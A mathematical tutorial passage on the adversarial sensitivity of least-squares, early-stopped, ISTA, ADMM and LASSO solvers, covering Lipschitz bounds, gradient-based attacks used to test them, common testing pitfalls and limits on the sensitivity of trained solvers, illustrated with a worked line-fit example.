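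For the first 25 steps, the constant stays at 1/σ_max ≈ 0.41 and the most effective perturbation lies along u_max, because the strongly stretched direction converges in one step while the weakly stretched one has barely begun to converge. From step 26 onwards, the most effective perturbation lies along u_min. The weakly stretched direction needs about κ² steps (602 here) to get 63 per cent of the way to its final value. A problem with κ = 1,000 would need about a million steps, so in practice a solver may stop long before its sensitivity comes near ‖A⁺‖.

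There is also a bound that does not involve σ_min. For μ up to 1/σ_max², the number y = μσ² lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − (1 − y)^T is at most 1 and at most Ty. It is therefore at most √(Ty), and dividing by σ gives

Lipschitz constant ≤ √(μT)

The sensitivity grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, however small σ_min is. In the line fit, this bound is 4.1 after 100 steps and 12.9 after 1,000.

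### The bias from stopping early

The low sensitivity comes with poor recovery of some lines, as the last column of the table shows. The line (1, −1) lies almost entirely along v_min, and after 100 steps the solver has recovered only 15 per cent of the component in that direction. It recovers the line (1, 1), which lies almost entirely along v_max, to within 0.002 after a single step.

Suppose there is no noise and the true unknowns are s. Let q = (1 − μσ_min²)^T, the fraction of the gap that remains along v_min. In that direction, the largest error an attacker can cause is

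q|v_minᵀs| + (1 − q)ε/σ_min

This is a weighted average of the true component and the attacker's full least-squares shift, so stopping early reduces the worst error along v_min only if the true component is smaller than that shift. With a budget of 0.1, the shift is 1.00. Stopping after 100 steps cuts the worst error from 1.00 to 0.16 for the line (1, 1), whose component along v_min is 0.002, but raises it to 1.35 for the line (1, −1), whose component is 1.41. The experimenter can't tell whether stopping early will help without knowing something about s.

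Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for random noise. According to Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, applied mathematicians have stopped such iterations early since at least 1974. Ali and colleagues take the limit of infinitely small steps, with t = μT held fixed. If the noise in each measurement has standard deviation ν, the expected squared error along vᵢ is

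(vᵢᵀs)² exp(−2tσᵢ²) + ν²(1 − exp(−tσᵢ²))²/σᵢ²

The bias term falls with time and the noise term rises. Ali and colleagues compared early stopping with ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖s‖² to the least-squares objective. If the penalty weight is the reciprocal of the stopping time, the expected error from early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

They also proved that each gradient descent iterate exactly solves a penalised least-squares problem, with a different penalty for each singular direction. In the line fit, the output after 100 steps minimises ‖x − As‖² plus 0.055 times the squared component of s along v_min, with no penalty along v_max.

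Faster solvers lose this protection sooner. *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping* (Wang, Zhou and Fu, 2022) studies gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. It matches a stopping time t to the ridge penalty 2/t², compared with 1/t for plain gradient descent, and proves that the expected error is at most 1.54 times that of ridge. The sensitivity of ridge regression is at most 1/(2√λ) for a penalty weight λ, so under this matching the bound grows in proportion to t instead of √t. Replacing plain gradient descent with an accelerated method while keeping the same T will therefore probably make the solver more sensitive.

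Early stopping adds little when the penalty is already strong. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) simulated ridge problems with 40 measurements and 100 unknowns. Stopping early lowered the expected error only when the ridge penalty was below about 0.306.

### Adding a penalty: proximal gradient descent

Many solvers minimise a penalised objective,

½‖x − As‖² + ρφ(s)

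where φ is a convex function that is small for plausible s, and ρ sets its weight. If φ has corners, as the l1 norm does, ordinary gradient steps don't work well. Proximal gradient descent alternates a gradient step on the first term with a proximal step, which moves a point z to the minimiser of

½‖z − w‖² + μρφ(w)

over all w. For the l1 norm, the proximal step is soft thresholding: it moves every entry towards zero by μρ and sets entries smaller than that to zero. The resulting algorithm is the iterative soft thresholding algorithm, ISTA.

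With M = I − μAᵀA, one full step is

s_{t+1} = prox(Ms_t + μAᵀx)

The proximal step makes the output nonlinear in x, so singular directions no longer evolve separately. But it is nonexpansive, which means that it never increases the distance between two points. Sofer and colleagues build their Proposition 2 on this fact. Let d_t be the difference between the clean and perturbed iterates after t steps. Then

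‖d_{t+1}‖ ≤ ‖Md_t + μAᵀδ‖ ≤ ‖M‖‖d_t‖ + μ‖A‖‖δ‖

Since d₀ = 0, repeating this inequality T times gives their bound. In its general form the step size and matrices may differ from step to step:

C = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (‖M_{t+1}‖ ⋯ ‖M_{T−1}‖) μ_t‖B_t‖

The proof is correct with B_t = Aᵀ, but not with the paper's definition, B_t = μ_tAᵀ, because both the formula and the proof already multiply by μ_t. With the paper's definition, the formula gives 0.068 for one step on the line fit, although the true Lipschitz constant without a penalty is 0.41.

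For a fixed step size μ = 1/σ_max² and independent columns, ‖M‖ = 1 − 1/κ² and the sum becomes

C = κ‖A⁺‖ · (1 − (1 − 1/κ²)^T)

For gradient descent without a penalty, the exact constant from step 26 onwards is this expression without the factor κ, so the bound is too large by a factor of 24.5. The exact constant is 37.6 after 100 steps and tends to 246. The bound is loose because it combines the strongest effect of a perturbation, which is along u_max, with the slowest decay, which is along v_min, although no single direction has both.

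The weighted-average form of the gradient step leads to a much better bound. In direction i, the difference after a gradient step is the average of its old value and δᵢ/σᵢ, with weights 1 − μσᵢ² and μσᵢ², where δᵢ = uᵢᵀδ. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the new squared difference is at most

(1 − μσᵢ²)dᵢ² + μδᵢ²

Adding up over all directions, and using the fact that the proximal step cannot increase the total, we get

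‖d_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − μσ_min²)‖d_t‖² + μ‖δ‖²

Repeating this from d₀ = 0 gives, for every convex penalty and every μ up to 1/σ_max²,

C ≤ √(1 − (1 − μσ_min²)^T)/σ_min

| Steps | Exact, no penalty | Averaging bound, any convex penalty | Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 1.29 | 4.05 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 3.92 | 37.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.11 | 9.01 | 199 |
| at convergence | 10.01 | 10.01 | 246 |

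In the limit of many steps, the averaging bound also shows that adding a convex penalty cannot make the estimate more sensitive than plain least squares, provided the columns of A are independent.

With fewer measurements than unknowns, some directions have σ = 0 and M leaves them unchanged, so ‖M‖ = 1. The bound in Proposition 2 then grows linearly with the number of steps T, and equals T/σ_max for μ = 1/σ_max². The averaging argument still works if zero replaces σ_min in the recursion, and it gives √(μT). Sofer and colleagues use a test problem with 256 measurements, 1,500 unknowns and standard Gaussian entries in A. The singular values of such a matrix lie roughly between 23 and 55. After 1,000 steps, Proposition 2 gives about 18 and √(μT) is about 0.58.

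Unlike the averaging bound, which requires M = I − μAᵀA, Proposition 2 allows M_t and B_t to be any matrices, so it also covers solvers whose matrices are learned in training.

### ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers, ADMM, solves the same penalised problem by keeping two copies of the unknowns. The copy s fits the measurements, the copy v obeys the penalty, and a third variable y accumulates their disagreement. Each iteration performs three updates:

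1. s ← M(v − y) + Bx, with M = 2λ(AᵀA + 2λI)⁻¹ and B = (AᵀA + 2λI)⁻¹Aᵀ
2. v ← prox(s + y)
3. y ← y + μ(s − v)

The number λ controls how strongly the algorithm pulls the two copies together. Proposition 3 of Sofer and colleagues bounds the Lipschitz constant after T iterations. For μ = 1 and fixed matrices it reduces to

C = ‖B‖(1 + 4‖M‖)^T

The base is greater than 1 for any λ, so the bound grows exponentially. With λ = 0.5 in the line fit, ‖M‖ ≈ 0.990, ‖B‖ ≈ 0.350, and each iteration multiplies the bound by almost 5.

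Without a penalty, the true sensitivity instead tends to ‖A⁺‖ as T grows. In this case, v equals s after every iteration and y stays at zero, so we can calculate the exact constant as we did for gradient descent. It is the largest value of (1 − (1 + σᵢ²/(2λ))^(−T))/σᵢ.

| Iterations | Exact, no penalty | T‖B‖, any convex penalty | Proposition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.2 million |
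| 100 | 6.30 | 35 | about 10⁶⁹ |

The proof of Proposition 3 bounds the changes in s, v and y separately and adds them up, which ignores how they cancel. The middle column comes from treating v and y together. Let z = s + y be the input to the proximal step. With μ = 1, the new v is prox(z) and the new y is z − prox(z), so v − y = 2prox(z) − z. This map is also nonexpansive. Substituting it into the next iteration gives

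z_next = ½z + (M − ½I)(2prox(z) − z) + Bx

The eigenvalues of M lie between 0 and 1, so M − ½I has norm at most ½. The first two terms together therefore cannot enlarge a difference in z, and each iteration adds at most ‖B‖ε to it. If v and y start at zero, s moves by at most T‖B‖ε after T iterations. This bound is still loose for large T, but it grows in proportion to T.

### A tighter bound for a network of layers

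Chouzenoux, Della Valle and Pesquet (2024), in *Stability Bounds for the Unfolded Forward-Backward Algorithm*, developed a more careful analysis of proximal gradient descent with a fixed number of steps, which they treat as the layers of a neural network. Forward-backward is another name for the same algorithm. Their version adds a smoothing term, so that layer k computes

s_k = prox(s_{k−1} − μ_k(AᵀA + D_kᵀD_k)s_{k−1} + μ_kAᵀx)

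The matrix D_k typically measures differences between neighbouring pixels, and its weight can vary from layer to layer. The analysis assumes that one set of perpendicular directions diagonalises AᵀA and every D_kᵀD_k. This assumption holds in image deblurring, where A is a blur, if D_k consists of difference filters and the image wraps around at its edges. The shared directions are then the waves of the Fourier transform.

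The measurements enter every layer through b = Aᵀx. Chouzenoux and colleagues therefore study a larger virtual network that carries the pair (s, b) from one layer to the next. The linear part of layer k becomes a matrix U_k acting on the pair, and the proximal step acts on s alone. They set θ₀ = 1 and compute

θ_k = θ₀‖U_k⋯U₁‖ + θ₁‖U_k⋯U₂‖ + … + θ_{k−1}‖U_k‖

After T layers, θ_T/2^(T−1) is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the virtual network.

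The usual approach multiplies the norms of all the layers, which assumes that each layer receives the worst possible output from the one before. The new bound uses the fact that every proximal step is the average of the identity and a nonexpansive map, a stronger property than nonexpansiveness. Its recursion in effect averages over all the ways of cutting the network into blocks of consecutive layers. Within each block, it multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so when one layer shrinks a direction that another enlarges, the two effects can cancel.

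There are 2^(T−1) ways to cut the network, but the recursion needs only T(T + 1)/2 norms, or 120 for 15 layers. Each norm takes little computation because the shared directions reduce it to the largest norm among a set of 2 × 2 matrices, one for each direction.

Chouzenoux and colleagues bound the change in s alone by ignoring b in the output of the last layer. For ten steps on the line fit with no smoothing term, this gives a bound of about 1.42 if we measure b so that its size equals that of the part of x in the range of A. Multiplying the layer norms gives 2.00, and Proposition 2 gives 4.05. The averaging bound is slightly lower, at 1.29, but does not cover a smoothing term.

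Their experiments use 256 × 256 images. With a 3 × 3 blur and identical layers, they compared one layer with 15 while varying the step size and a leakage factor, which shrinks b at every layer so that later layers rely less on the data. The bound on the virtual network stayed below 1 for a wider range of settings with 15 layers than with one. Without leakage, the constant of the virtual network always exceeds 1 because its output includes b unchanged. In a test with a 5 × 5 blur and step sizes typical of trained networks, the new bounds were much lower than the products of layer norms, though still above 1. They also found that starting from zero gives a lower bound than starting from Aᵀx, and proved this for small enough step sizes.

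These bounds limit the response to a change in b = Aᵀx, but an attacker changes x. If we measure b by its ordinary length, a change δ in x changes b by at most σ_max times the length of δ, and the blurs in the experiments have σ_max = 1. But the experiments give the directions of b unequal weights, and with those weights a change of length 1 in x can count as a change of up to 2.2 in b. The published values can therefore understate the sensitivity to x by a factor of up to 2.2. Chouzenoux and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not optimal.

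### Local sensitivity of the LASSO

With an l1 penalty, the objective ½‖x − As‖² + ρ‖s‖₁ is the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator). Its solutions usually have many entries that are exactly zero. The entries that are not zero form the active set I, and A_I is the matrix made from their columns. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero for these entries gives

s_I = A_I⁺x − ρ(A_IᵀA_I)⁻¹g

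where g lists their signs. As long as the active set and the signs stay the same, the second term is constant. A perturbation δ then shifts the estimate by exactly A_I⁺δ, and the local sensitivity is ‖A_I⁺‖ = 1/σ_min(A_I).

*LASSO reloaded* (Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel, 2022) proves that the active set stays the same for small enough perturbations if the active columns are independent and every inactive column a_j satisfies |a_jᵀ(x − As)| < ρ. The active set and signs are locally constant at almost every x. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) shows that the exceptions lie in a finite number of flat sets of lower dimension.

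In the line fit with the original measurements and ρ = 1, both coefficients are active and the estimate is (0.667, 1). The penalty biases the intercept by a third but does not reduce the sensitivity, which is still 10.01. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift this estimate by 1.00, just as in plain least squares. Raising ρ to 4 removes the intercept, and the estimate becomes (0, 0.669). Only the slope column, which has length 1.74, is then active, so the local sensitivity falls to 0.58.

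That figure is misleading unless the budget is very small. A perturbation of length 0.047 along u_min is enough to bring the intercept back into the active set, and after that the sensitivity along u_min returns to 10.01. With a budget of 0.1, the local figure implies a shift of at most 0.058, but an attacker can shift the estimate by 0.53 by pushing along u_min.

The estimate does not jump when the active set changes in this way. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the coefficients are continuous functions of the measurements. Berk and colleagues describe the boundary itself, where some inactive columns satisfy |a_jᵀ(x − As)| = ρ. If these columns and the active ones are independent, the estimate still has a derivative in every direction δ, equal to A_K⁺δ, where K contains the active set and possibly some of the boundary columns, depending on δ.

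Without that independence, the solution may not be unique. Berk and colleagues give an example with two measurements and three unknowns in which ρ = 1 has a single solution, (0, ¼, 0), but every ρ slightly below 1 has a line segment of solutions. Meng, Wu and Yang (2024) showed in *Lipschitz continuity of solution multifunctions of extended $\ell_1$ regularization problems* that the solution set still changes Lipschitz-continuously with the measurements, assuming only that the rows of A are independent. The space of measurements and penalty weights splits into finitely many pieces, each with its own Lipschitz constant. A straight path from the clean to the perturbed measurements crosses some of these pieces, so the solution set shifts by at most the largest constant times the size of the perturbation.

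If the columns of A are independent, removing some of them cannot lower the smallest singular value, so no piece is more sensitive to the measurements than plain least squares. With more unknowns than measurements, the LASSO can be much more sensitive. Let A have columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.1), and let the measurements be x = (1, 0.05). The smallest singular value of A is 1, so the shortest least-squares solution moves by at most ε. But for small ρ the LASSO combines the first and third columns, because that gives a smaller l1 norm. These columns are nearly parallel, and the matrix they form has a pseudoinverse of norm 14.2. Adding 0.01 to the second measurement shifts the LASSO estimate by 0.14.

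Changing the penalty weight ρ also shifts the estimate. If only ρ changes and the active set stays fixed, Berk and colleagues bound the shift per unit of ρ by √|I|/σ_min(A_I)², where |I| is the number of active entries. The bound is 142 for the line fit with both coefficients active. The actual shift per unit is 0.33 when both coefficients are positive, but it reaches 142 when the intercept is positive and the slope is negative. At that rate, a penalty weight of 0.01 is enough to reduce the intercept of the line (1, −1) to zero.

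### A lower bound on the LASSO's error under attack

Upper bounds do not show whether any attack can do much damage. Oymak, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi (2013), in *Simple Bounds for Noisy Linear Inverse Problems with Exact Side Information*, give a lower bound for a version of the LASSO that minimises ‖x − As‖² subject to ‖s‖₁ being no larger than its true value. They assume that A has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/n and measure the error from the true s.

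If the noise z does not depend on A, the error is at most about

‖z‖ · ω/(√n − ω)

with high probability. The number ω is the Gaussian width, and ω² acts as an effective number of unknowns. For a signal with k nonzero entries out of m, ω² is at most 2k log(2m/k). With 10,000 unknowns, 5 of them nonzero, and 2,500 measurements, the error is at most about 0.22‖z‖.

An attacker who knows A can do better by choosing z = −As. This cancels the signal, so the measurements become zero and the solver returns zero. The error is ‖s‖, and since a random A of this kind roughly preserves the length of a fixed vector, ‖z‖ is close to ‖s‖. Oymak and colleagues conclude that the worst-case error is at least about ‖z‖. They also prove that no noise vector can cause an error of more than about

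2√n‖z‖/(√n − ω)

In the same example, this is 2.4‖z‖, so the attacker's error is at least four times the limit for noise that does not depend on A.

Cancelling the whole signal takes a perturbation as large as the signal, but a smaller perturbation can cancel part of it. If the attacker subtracts a fraction c of As, the altered measurements are exactly those of (1 − c)s. That vector satisfies the constraint and fits the altered measurements perfectly, so it is a solution, and its error is again about ‖z‖.

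## Testing a solver by attacking it

Solvers that add a penalty or stop early often have no exact formula for the worst-case shift, but we can bound it from both sides. The shift caused by any perturbation within the budget is a lower bound. For a Euclidean budget, ε times a valid Lipschitz bound is an upper bound. A test should report both, because an attack that does little damage may be weak, and an upper bound may be large only because it is loose.

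### The smallest singular value and the Jacobian

We first compute σ_min, because we will compare the solver's shift with the worst-case shift of plain least squares, which is ε/σ_min. If A is small enough, we can compute its full singular value decomposition. For a larger A, we can use inverse iteration. We start with a random unit vector v, solve AᵀAw = v for w, replace v by w/‖w‖, and repeat. Each solve divides the component of v along vᵢ by σᵢ², so the component along v_min soon dominates. In the line fit, each round multiplies the ratio of that component to the other by 602.

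The estimate of σ_min is then ‖Av‖. When the columns of A are independent, ‖Av‖ is never below σ_min, so stopping the iteration too soon makes least squares look less sensitive than it is. When there are more unknowns than measurements and the rows of A are independent, the same method works with AAᵀ in place of AᵀA.

The next step is to differentiate the solver. Sofer and colleagues point out that many iterative solvers are differentiable from end to end. Automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, can therefore apply the chain rule through all T steps. This lets us multiply vectors by J and Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the measurements. The power method needs only these products to find J's largest singular value, so we don't have to write J out. For the line fit, this reproduces the exact values, 10.01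 with a converged solver and 1.53 with gradient descent stopped after 100 steps.

With a penalty, J usually depends on x. Multiplying its norm by ε then predicts the shift only for small budgets, and for larger ones the prediction can be too high or too low. A bound that holds everywhere needs the Lipschitz constant. Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) note in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for a fully connected network with two layers.

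### Gradient attacks

The common attacks come from research on image classifiers. They need a loss L, which for an estimator is usually the squared shift or the squared distance from the true signal.

The fast gradient sign method changes every measurement by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

It needs only one gradient and is designed for l∞ budgets. It works well if the loss is close to linear over the whole budget.

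The basic iterative method takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here clipping resets any entry outside the range from −ε to ε to the nearer limit.

Recomputing the gradient can matter a lot even for a linear estimator. In the line fit, the clean estimate is (1, 1). Suppose the true intercept and slope are both 0.99, and let L be the squared distance between the estimate and the true values. With ε = 0.1, the fast gradient sign method raises all three measurements by 0.1, which moves the estimate by only 0.10. The basic iterative method with α = 0.01 starts in the same direction, but after one step the gradient for the last measurement changes sign. After 12 steps the perturbation is (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which moves the estimate by 1.44, the largest shift possible.

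The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget. For an estimator, it looks for a perturbation that is both small and damaging by minimising ‖δ‖² − cL, where the constant c sets the trade-off. With plain gradient descent, each step is

δ ← δ − α(2δ − c∇L)

For least squares, if L is the squared shift, the objective in this form is ‖δ‖² − c‖A⁺δ‖². The best perturbation is zero for c below σ_min² (0.00998 in the line fit) and grows without bound along u_min for c above it. The direction is right, but c does not control the size, so we have to rescale δ to the budget afterwards. Genzel and colleagues chose a fixed budget for their attacks partly because it gives precise control over the noise level. According to *An ADMM Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018), naive gradient descent can give very poor results for the l∞ version of the Carlini–Wagner attack,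 so that attack caps the l∞ norm and lowers the cap step by step.

### The iterated attack on plain least squares

For a Euclidean budget, the iterated attack uses the gradient itself instead of its signs:

δ ← P(δ + αg)

where P shrinks any vector longer than ε back to length ε. If L is half the squared shift, then g = (A⁺)ᵀA⁺δ for least squares. Each step multiplies the component of δ along uᵢ by 1 + α/σᵢ², and the rescaling affects all components equally. The component along u_min therefore grows fastest, and the attack converges to ±εu_min from any start that has some component in that direction. For large α it becomes the power method.

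In the line fit with a budget of 0.1, the perturbation (0.058, 0.058, 0.058) is a poor starting point that shifts the estimate by 0.058. One step with a large α raises the shift to 1.0000, close to the maximum of 1.0008. Every solver test should include this calculation, because code that fails to reproduce ε/σ_min on plain least squares can't be trusted on harder problems.

The attack cannot start from δ = 0 when L is the squared shift. The shift is zero there, and so is its gradient.

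### Several starting points

With a penalty, the attack can stop at a perturbation far from the worst one. In the LASSO example with ρ = 4 and a budget of 0.1, an attack that starts where the intercept is zero follows the slope column of A and ends with a shift of 0.058. To reach the shift of 0.53, it has to start from a perturbation that already makes the intercept nonzero.

This happens about one time in four if we choose the starting point at random among perturbations of length 0.1. Ten independent starts would all miss it about one time in twenty. A tester who ran the attack once and reported 0.058 would probably conclude that the penalty had made the solver safe. The upper bound for any convex penalty is 1.00, so a report on this solver should give the worst-case shift as between 0.53 and 1.00.

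Genzel and colleagues also kept the worst perturbation from several random starts. They attacked total-variation minimisation, a classical method that penalises differences between neighbouring entries or pixels, by differentiating through the ADMM iterations that solve it. Differentiating through many iterations took too much memory and time and accumulated errors, so they used fewer iterations and started them from values computed in advance.

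We can use least squares to check whether such a shortcut is sound. Suppose gradient descent with μ = 1/σ_max² starts from the converged estimate for the current δ and takes 10 more steps, and we differentiate only through those. With a large α, each update then multiplies the ratio of the u_min component to the u_max component by about 10, instead of 602, so the attack still finds u_min, but more slowly. Differentiating through a single step would not work, because it gives both directions the same weight. Whichever gradient we use, we should measure the final shift with a full run of the solver.

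### Experiments on solvers with no trained parts

Sofer and colleagues tested whether classical solvers are vulnerable in practice. In their main experiment, they recovered a signal with 1,500 entries, only 5 of them nonzero, from 256 measurements. The nonzero entries have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.01. They wrote the problem as a LASSO with ρ = 0.01 and solved it with ISTA and ADMM. They attacked both with the basic iterative method and with a variant that adds Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient further along the path of the previous steps.

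In one example with an l∞ budget of 0.025, the clean and attacked measurements look almost identical when plotted, but the attack made ISTA converge more slowly and to a substantially different signal. The average shift over 1,200 trials, for budgets from 0.005 to 0.085, is reported as curves rather than as a table of values. Both attacks moved the output of both solvers, with only minor differences between ISTA and ADMM.

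The budgets run from 0.5 to 8.5 times the noise level. At the largest budget, a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of up to 16 × 0.085 = 1.36, about 8 per cent of the typical length of the measurements. Such a perturbation would move the shortest least-squares solution by at most 0.06, since σ_min is about 23. It would typically move the output of an estimator given the positions of the 5 nonzero entries by at most about 0.1. A LASSO shift above 0.1 would therefore mean that the attack exploits the fact that the solver has to select which entries to use.

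The weak penalty gives the LASSO much of that freedom. At a solution, every column a_j must satisfy |a_jᵀ(x − As)| ≤ 0.01. At the true signal, the residual is the noise, and these products have a standard deviation of about 0.16. The LASSO therefore has to fit most of the noise, which takes many more than 5 active columns, and it likewise fits most of an attacker's perturbation. A larger ρ might have given smaller shifts.

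An attack on ISTA or ADMM changes the objective that the solver minimises, which moves the minimum. If that minimum is unique, all converged solvers return it, so any difference between them comes from the attack, which computes gradients through each solver's own steps and so arrives at different perturbations. Sofer and colleagues explain the small differences they found between ISTA and ADMM this way. They also suggest choosing a less sensitive solver as a partial defence, and an earlier workshop paper by two of them, *On the Interpretable Adversarial Sensitivity of Iterative Optimizers* (2023), reports that solvers of the same problem vary in sensitivity. This advice makes sense for solvers that stop early, because their sensitivity does differ. Among converged solvers, one that seems safer has probably just faced a weaker attack. Giving each solver the perturbation designed for the other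 would settle the question.

The other two experiments go beyond least squares. Robust principal component analysis splits a data matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. Sofer and colleagues used a non-convex solver on the Yale Face Database to separate 11 photographs of one person into an expressionless face and the changes due to expression. They attacked one subject's images with the basic iterative method at ε = 0.07 and another's with the Carlini–Wagner attack. The changes to the photographs were hardly visible, but the mouths and eyes in the output were blurred. On simulated data, with 100 trials for each budget from 0.003 to 0.03, the solver was also sensitive to both iterated sign attacks.

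In the beamforming experiment, a transmitter with 12 antennas chooses how to combine its signals to send data to 4 receivers as fast as possible. The input is a set of matrices that describe the radio channels, so this attack resembles a change to A more than a change to x. Over 100 simulated channels, the budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.2, which allowed changes of 0.5 to 32.9 per cent in the norm of the channel matrices. At ε = 0.15, the attack reduced the data rate as much as raising the noise power by over 50 per cent would. Engineers can judge the damage from that comparison, but a budget that large is hard to call imperceptible.

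### Tests that mislead

Many solver tests use only random noise. Genzel and colleagues measured how much error such tests can miss, using total-variation minimisation on two problems. The first is to recover signals with 256 entries from 100 random measurements, and the second is to recover 256 × 256 images from part of their Fourier transform. The table gives the average error over 50 test signals, as a percentage of the signal's norm.

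| Problem | Perturbation, % of measurements | Error, random noise | Error, worst perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| signals | 1 | 1.79 | 3.36 |
| signals | 6 | 9.74 | 17.21 |
| images | 1 | 1.18 | 4.34 |
| images | 8 | 5.52 | 20.72 |

The attack roughly doubles the error for the signals and nearly quadruples it for the images. These figures may make the solver look slightly more robust than it would be in practice, because Genzel and colleagues tuned the solver to each noise level, which a defender would not normally know.

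A perturbation designed for one solver can be a poor test of another. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, designed perturbations for neural networks and found that they barely affected a classical method based on sparsity. But *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) reports that l1 minimisation is also sensitive to perturbations designed for it. Weitzner and Giryes (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Universal Adversarial Attacks and Sparse Representations*, found the same for sparse coding algorithms. Researchers still disagree about whether classical or learned methods are more stable, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026).

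Another choice is whether to perturb the signal or the measurements. Antun and colleagues mostly searched for a small change d to the image, which changes the measurements by Ad, because it is easy to compare the original and altered images and judge whether the reconstruction is acceptable. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, objected that this misses the instability caused by small singular values. Their example is the matrix A = [1, 0; 0, q], where q is tiny, with its exact inverse as the solver. Changing the second entry of the signal by ε changes the reconstruction by only ε, but changing the second measurement by ε changes it by ε/q, which can be very large.

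The objection applies to every least-squares problem with independent columns. Since A⁺Ad = d, a signal attack that changes the signal by d moves the estimate by exactly d, so it gives an amplification of 1 for the line fit instead of 10.01. Raj and colleagues add that some perturbations of the measurements cannot be written as Ad, and that errors in the matrix itself may produce them. Excluding these perturbations makes no difference to least squares, ISTA or ADMM, which use the measurements only through Aᵀx, but it can matter for a neural network that takes x directly. Signal attacks are still useful for testing whether a solver confuses two nearly identical images. They separate faults in the solver from ill-conditioning in the problem, but an attacker who controls the sensors can exploit both.

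Shift and error are also easy to confuse. Raj and colleagues score a solver by the largest squared distance between its output and the true image, averaged over a test set, so the score includes any error the solver makes on clean data. In another experiment by Genzel and colleagues, on images of handwritten digits, total-variation minimisation had an average error of 15.3 per cent with no perturbation and 18.2 per cent under an attack of 0.5 per cent, so most of the error was present without the attack. Whether an attack maximises shift or error also affects which perturbation it finds. Antun and colleagues tried both on one network and got very different artefacts. A perturbation chosen to maximise the error still gives a valid lower bound on the largest possible shift, though perhaps a weak one.

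Budgets in different norms can't be compared by ε alone. Auras and colleagues attacked several solvers with an l∞ budget of 0.2 on 512 measurements, which allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to about 4.5. A solver that withstands an l2 budget of 0.2 might fail that attack badly. It is best to state the norm, ε and n, and give the Euclidean length of the perturbation found as a percentage of the length of x.

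Finally, the test should stop the solver where the deployed solver stops. If the deployed solver runs to convergence, a test at 100 steps gives 1.53ε for the line fit, when the true figure is 10.01ε. An attack on the first 10 steps is worse, because it settles on u_max, which moves the converged estimate by only 0.41ε. Stopping early can also overstate the shift, because an attack can slow convergence, as in the ISTA example, and part of the measured distance may disappear with more steps. Running both the clean and the attacked problem for twice as many steps shows whether the shift has settled.

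A stability inequality from Auras and colleagues also gives a partial check for any convex penalty. It implies that, at exact solutions, the fitted values As cannot move further than the measurements did. If they move further by more than rounding error, the solver has not converged. Passing this check proves little, since gradient descent on the line fit passes it after a single step.

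## What training does to a solver's sensitivity

Training can raise or lower a solver's sensitivity. But any solver, trained or not, that recovers every s exactly from clean measurements As has a Lipschitz constant of at least ‖A⁺‖. Training can therefore make a solver less sensitive than least squares only if it fails to recover some signals exactly.

### The limit for exact solvers

Let f be a solver with f(As) = s for every s. The clean measurements of s and s + v_min differ by Av_min = σ_min u_min, which has length σ_min. The outputs differ by v_min, which has length 1, so the output moves 1/σ_min = ‖A⁺‖ times as far as the input.

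Boyd proved that no exact linear estimator improves on least squares. The argument above also applies to nonlinear solvers, including neural networks. When there are more unknowns than measurements, no solver can recover every s. The argument still holds, though, for a solver that recovers s whenever s is the shortest solution that fits its measurements.

Solvers that are only approximately exact obey a similar limit. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant C and makes errors of size e₁ on s and e₂ on s + tv_min. Its two outputs are at least t − e₁ − e₂ apart, but they can be at most Ctσ_min apart, so

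e₁ + e₂ ≥ t(1 − Cσ_min)

In the line fit, halving the sensitivity C to about 5 means that the errors on two such lines add up to at least half the distance between them. Gradient descent stopped after 100 steps has a C of 1.53, and its errors on the lines (0, 0) and (1, −1) are 0 and 1.20, which add up to almost exactly the minimum for that C. Training could not lower that total without raising C.

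Auras and colleagues make the same point about problems whose singular values shrink towards zero. The solver's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as it approaches the pseudoinverse for these problems, so any fixed small constant rules out accurate reconstruction. They also cite a study in which limiting denoising networks to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 drastically reduced their performance.

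### Solvers for a restricted set of signals

A solver that only has to recover signals from some set S can be much less sensitive. The same argument, applied to pairs of signals in S, gives

C ≥ max of ‖s − s′‖/‖A(s − s′)‖ over all pairs s ≠ s′ in S

If this maximum is finite, some solver has a Lipschitz constant equal to it. Exact recovery has this constant on the clean measurements of signals in S, and Kirszbraun's theorem extends any such map to all measurements without raising the constant. The theorem does not give a practical way to compute the solver.

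Suppose every line we care about has an intercept equal to its slope. The limit in the line fit then drops from 10.01 to 0.41, and a single matrix attains it. But given clean measurements of the line (1, −1), that matrix returns about (−0.002, −0.002).

Sparsity is the most common restriction. If S contains all signals with at most k nonzero entries, their differences are all the vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries. The limit becomes the largest value of ‖A_J⁺‖ over all sets J of 2k columns, where A_J contains only the columns in J, which must be linearly independent for every J. The limit therefore depends on the worst set of 2k columns, and σ_min of the full matrix may be a poor guide to it.

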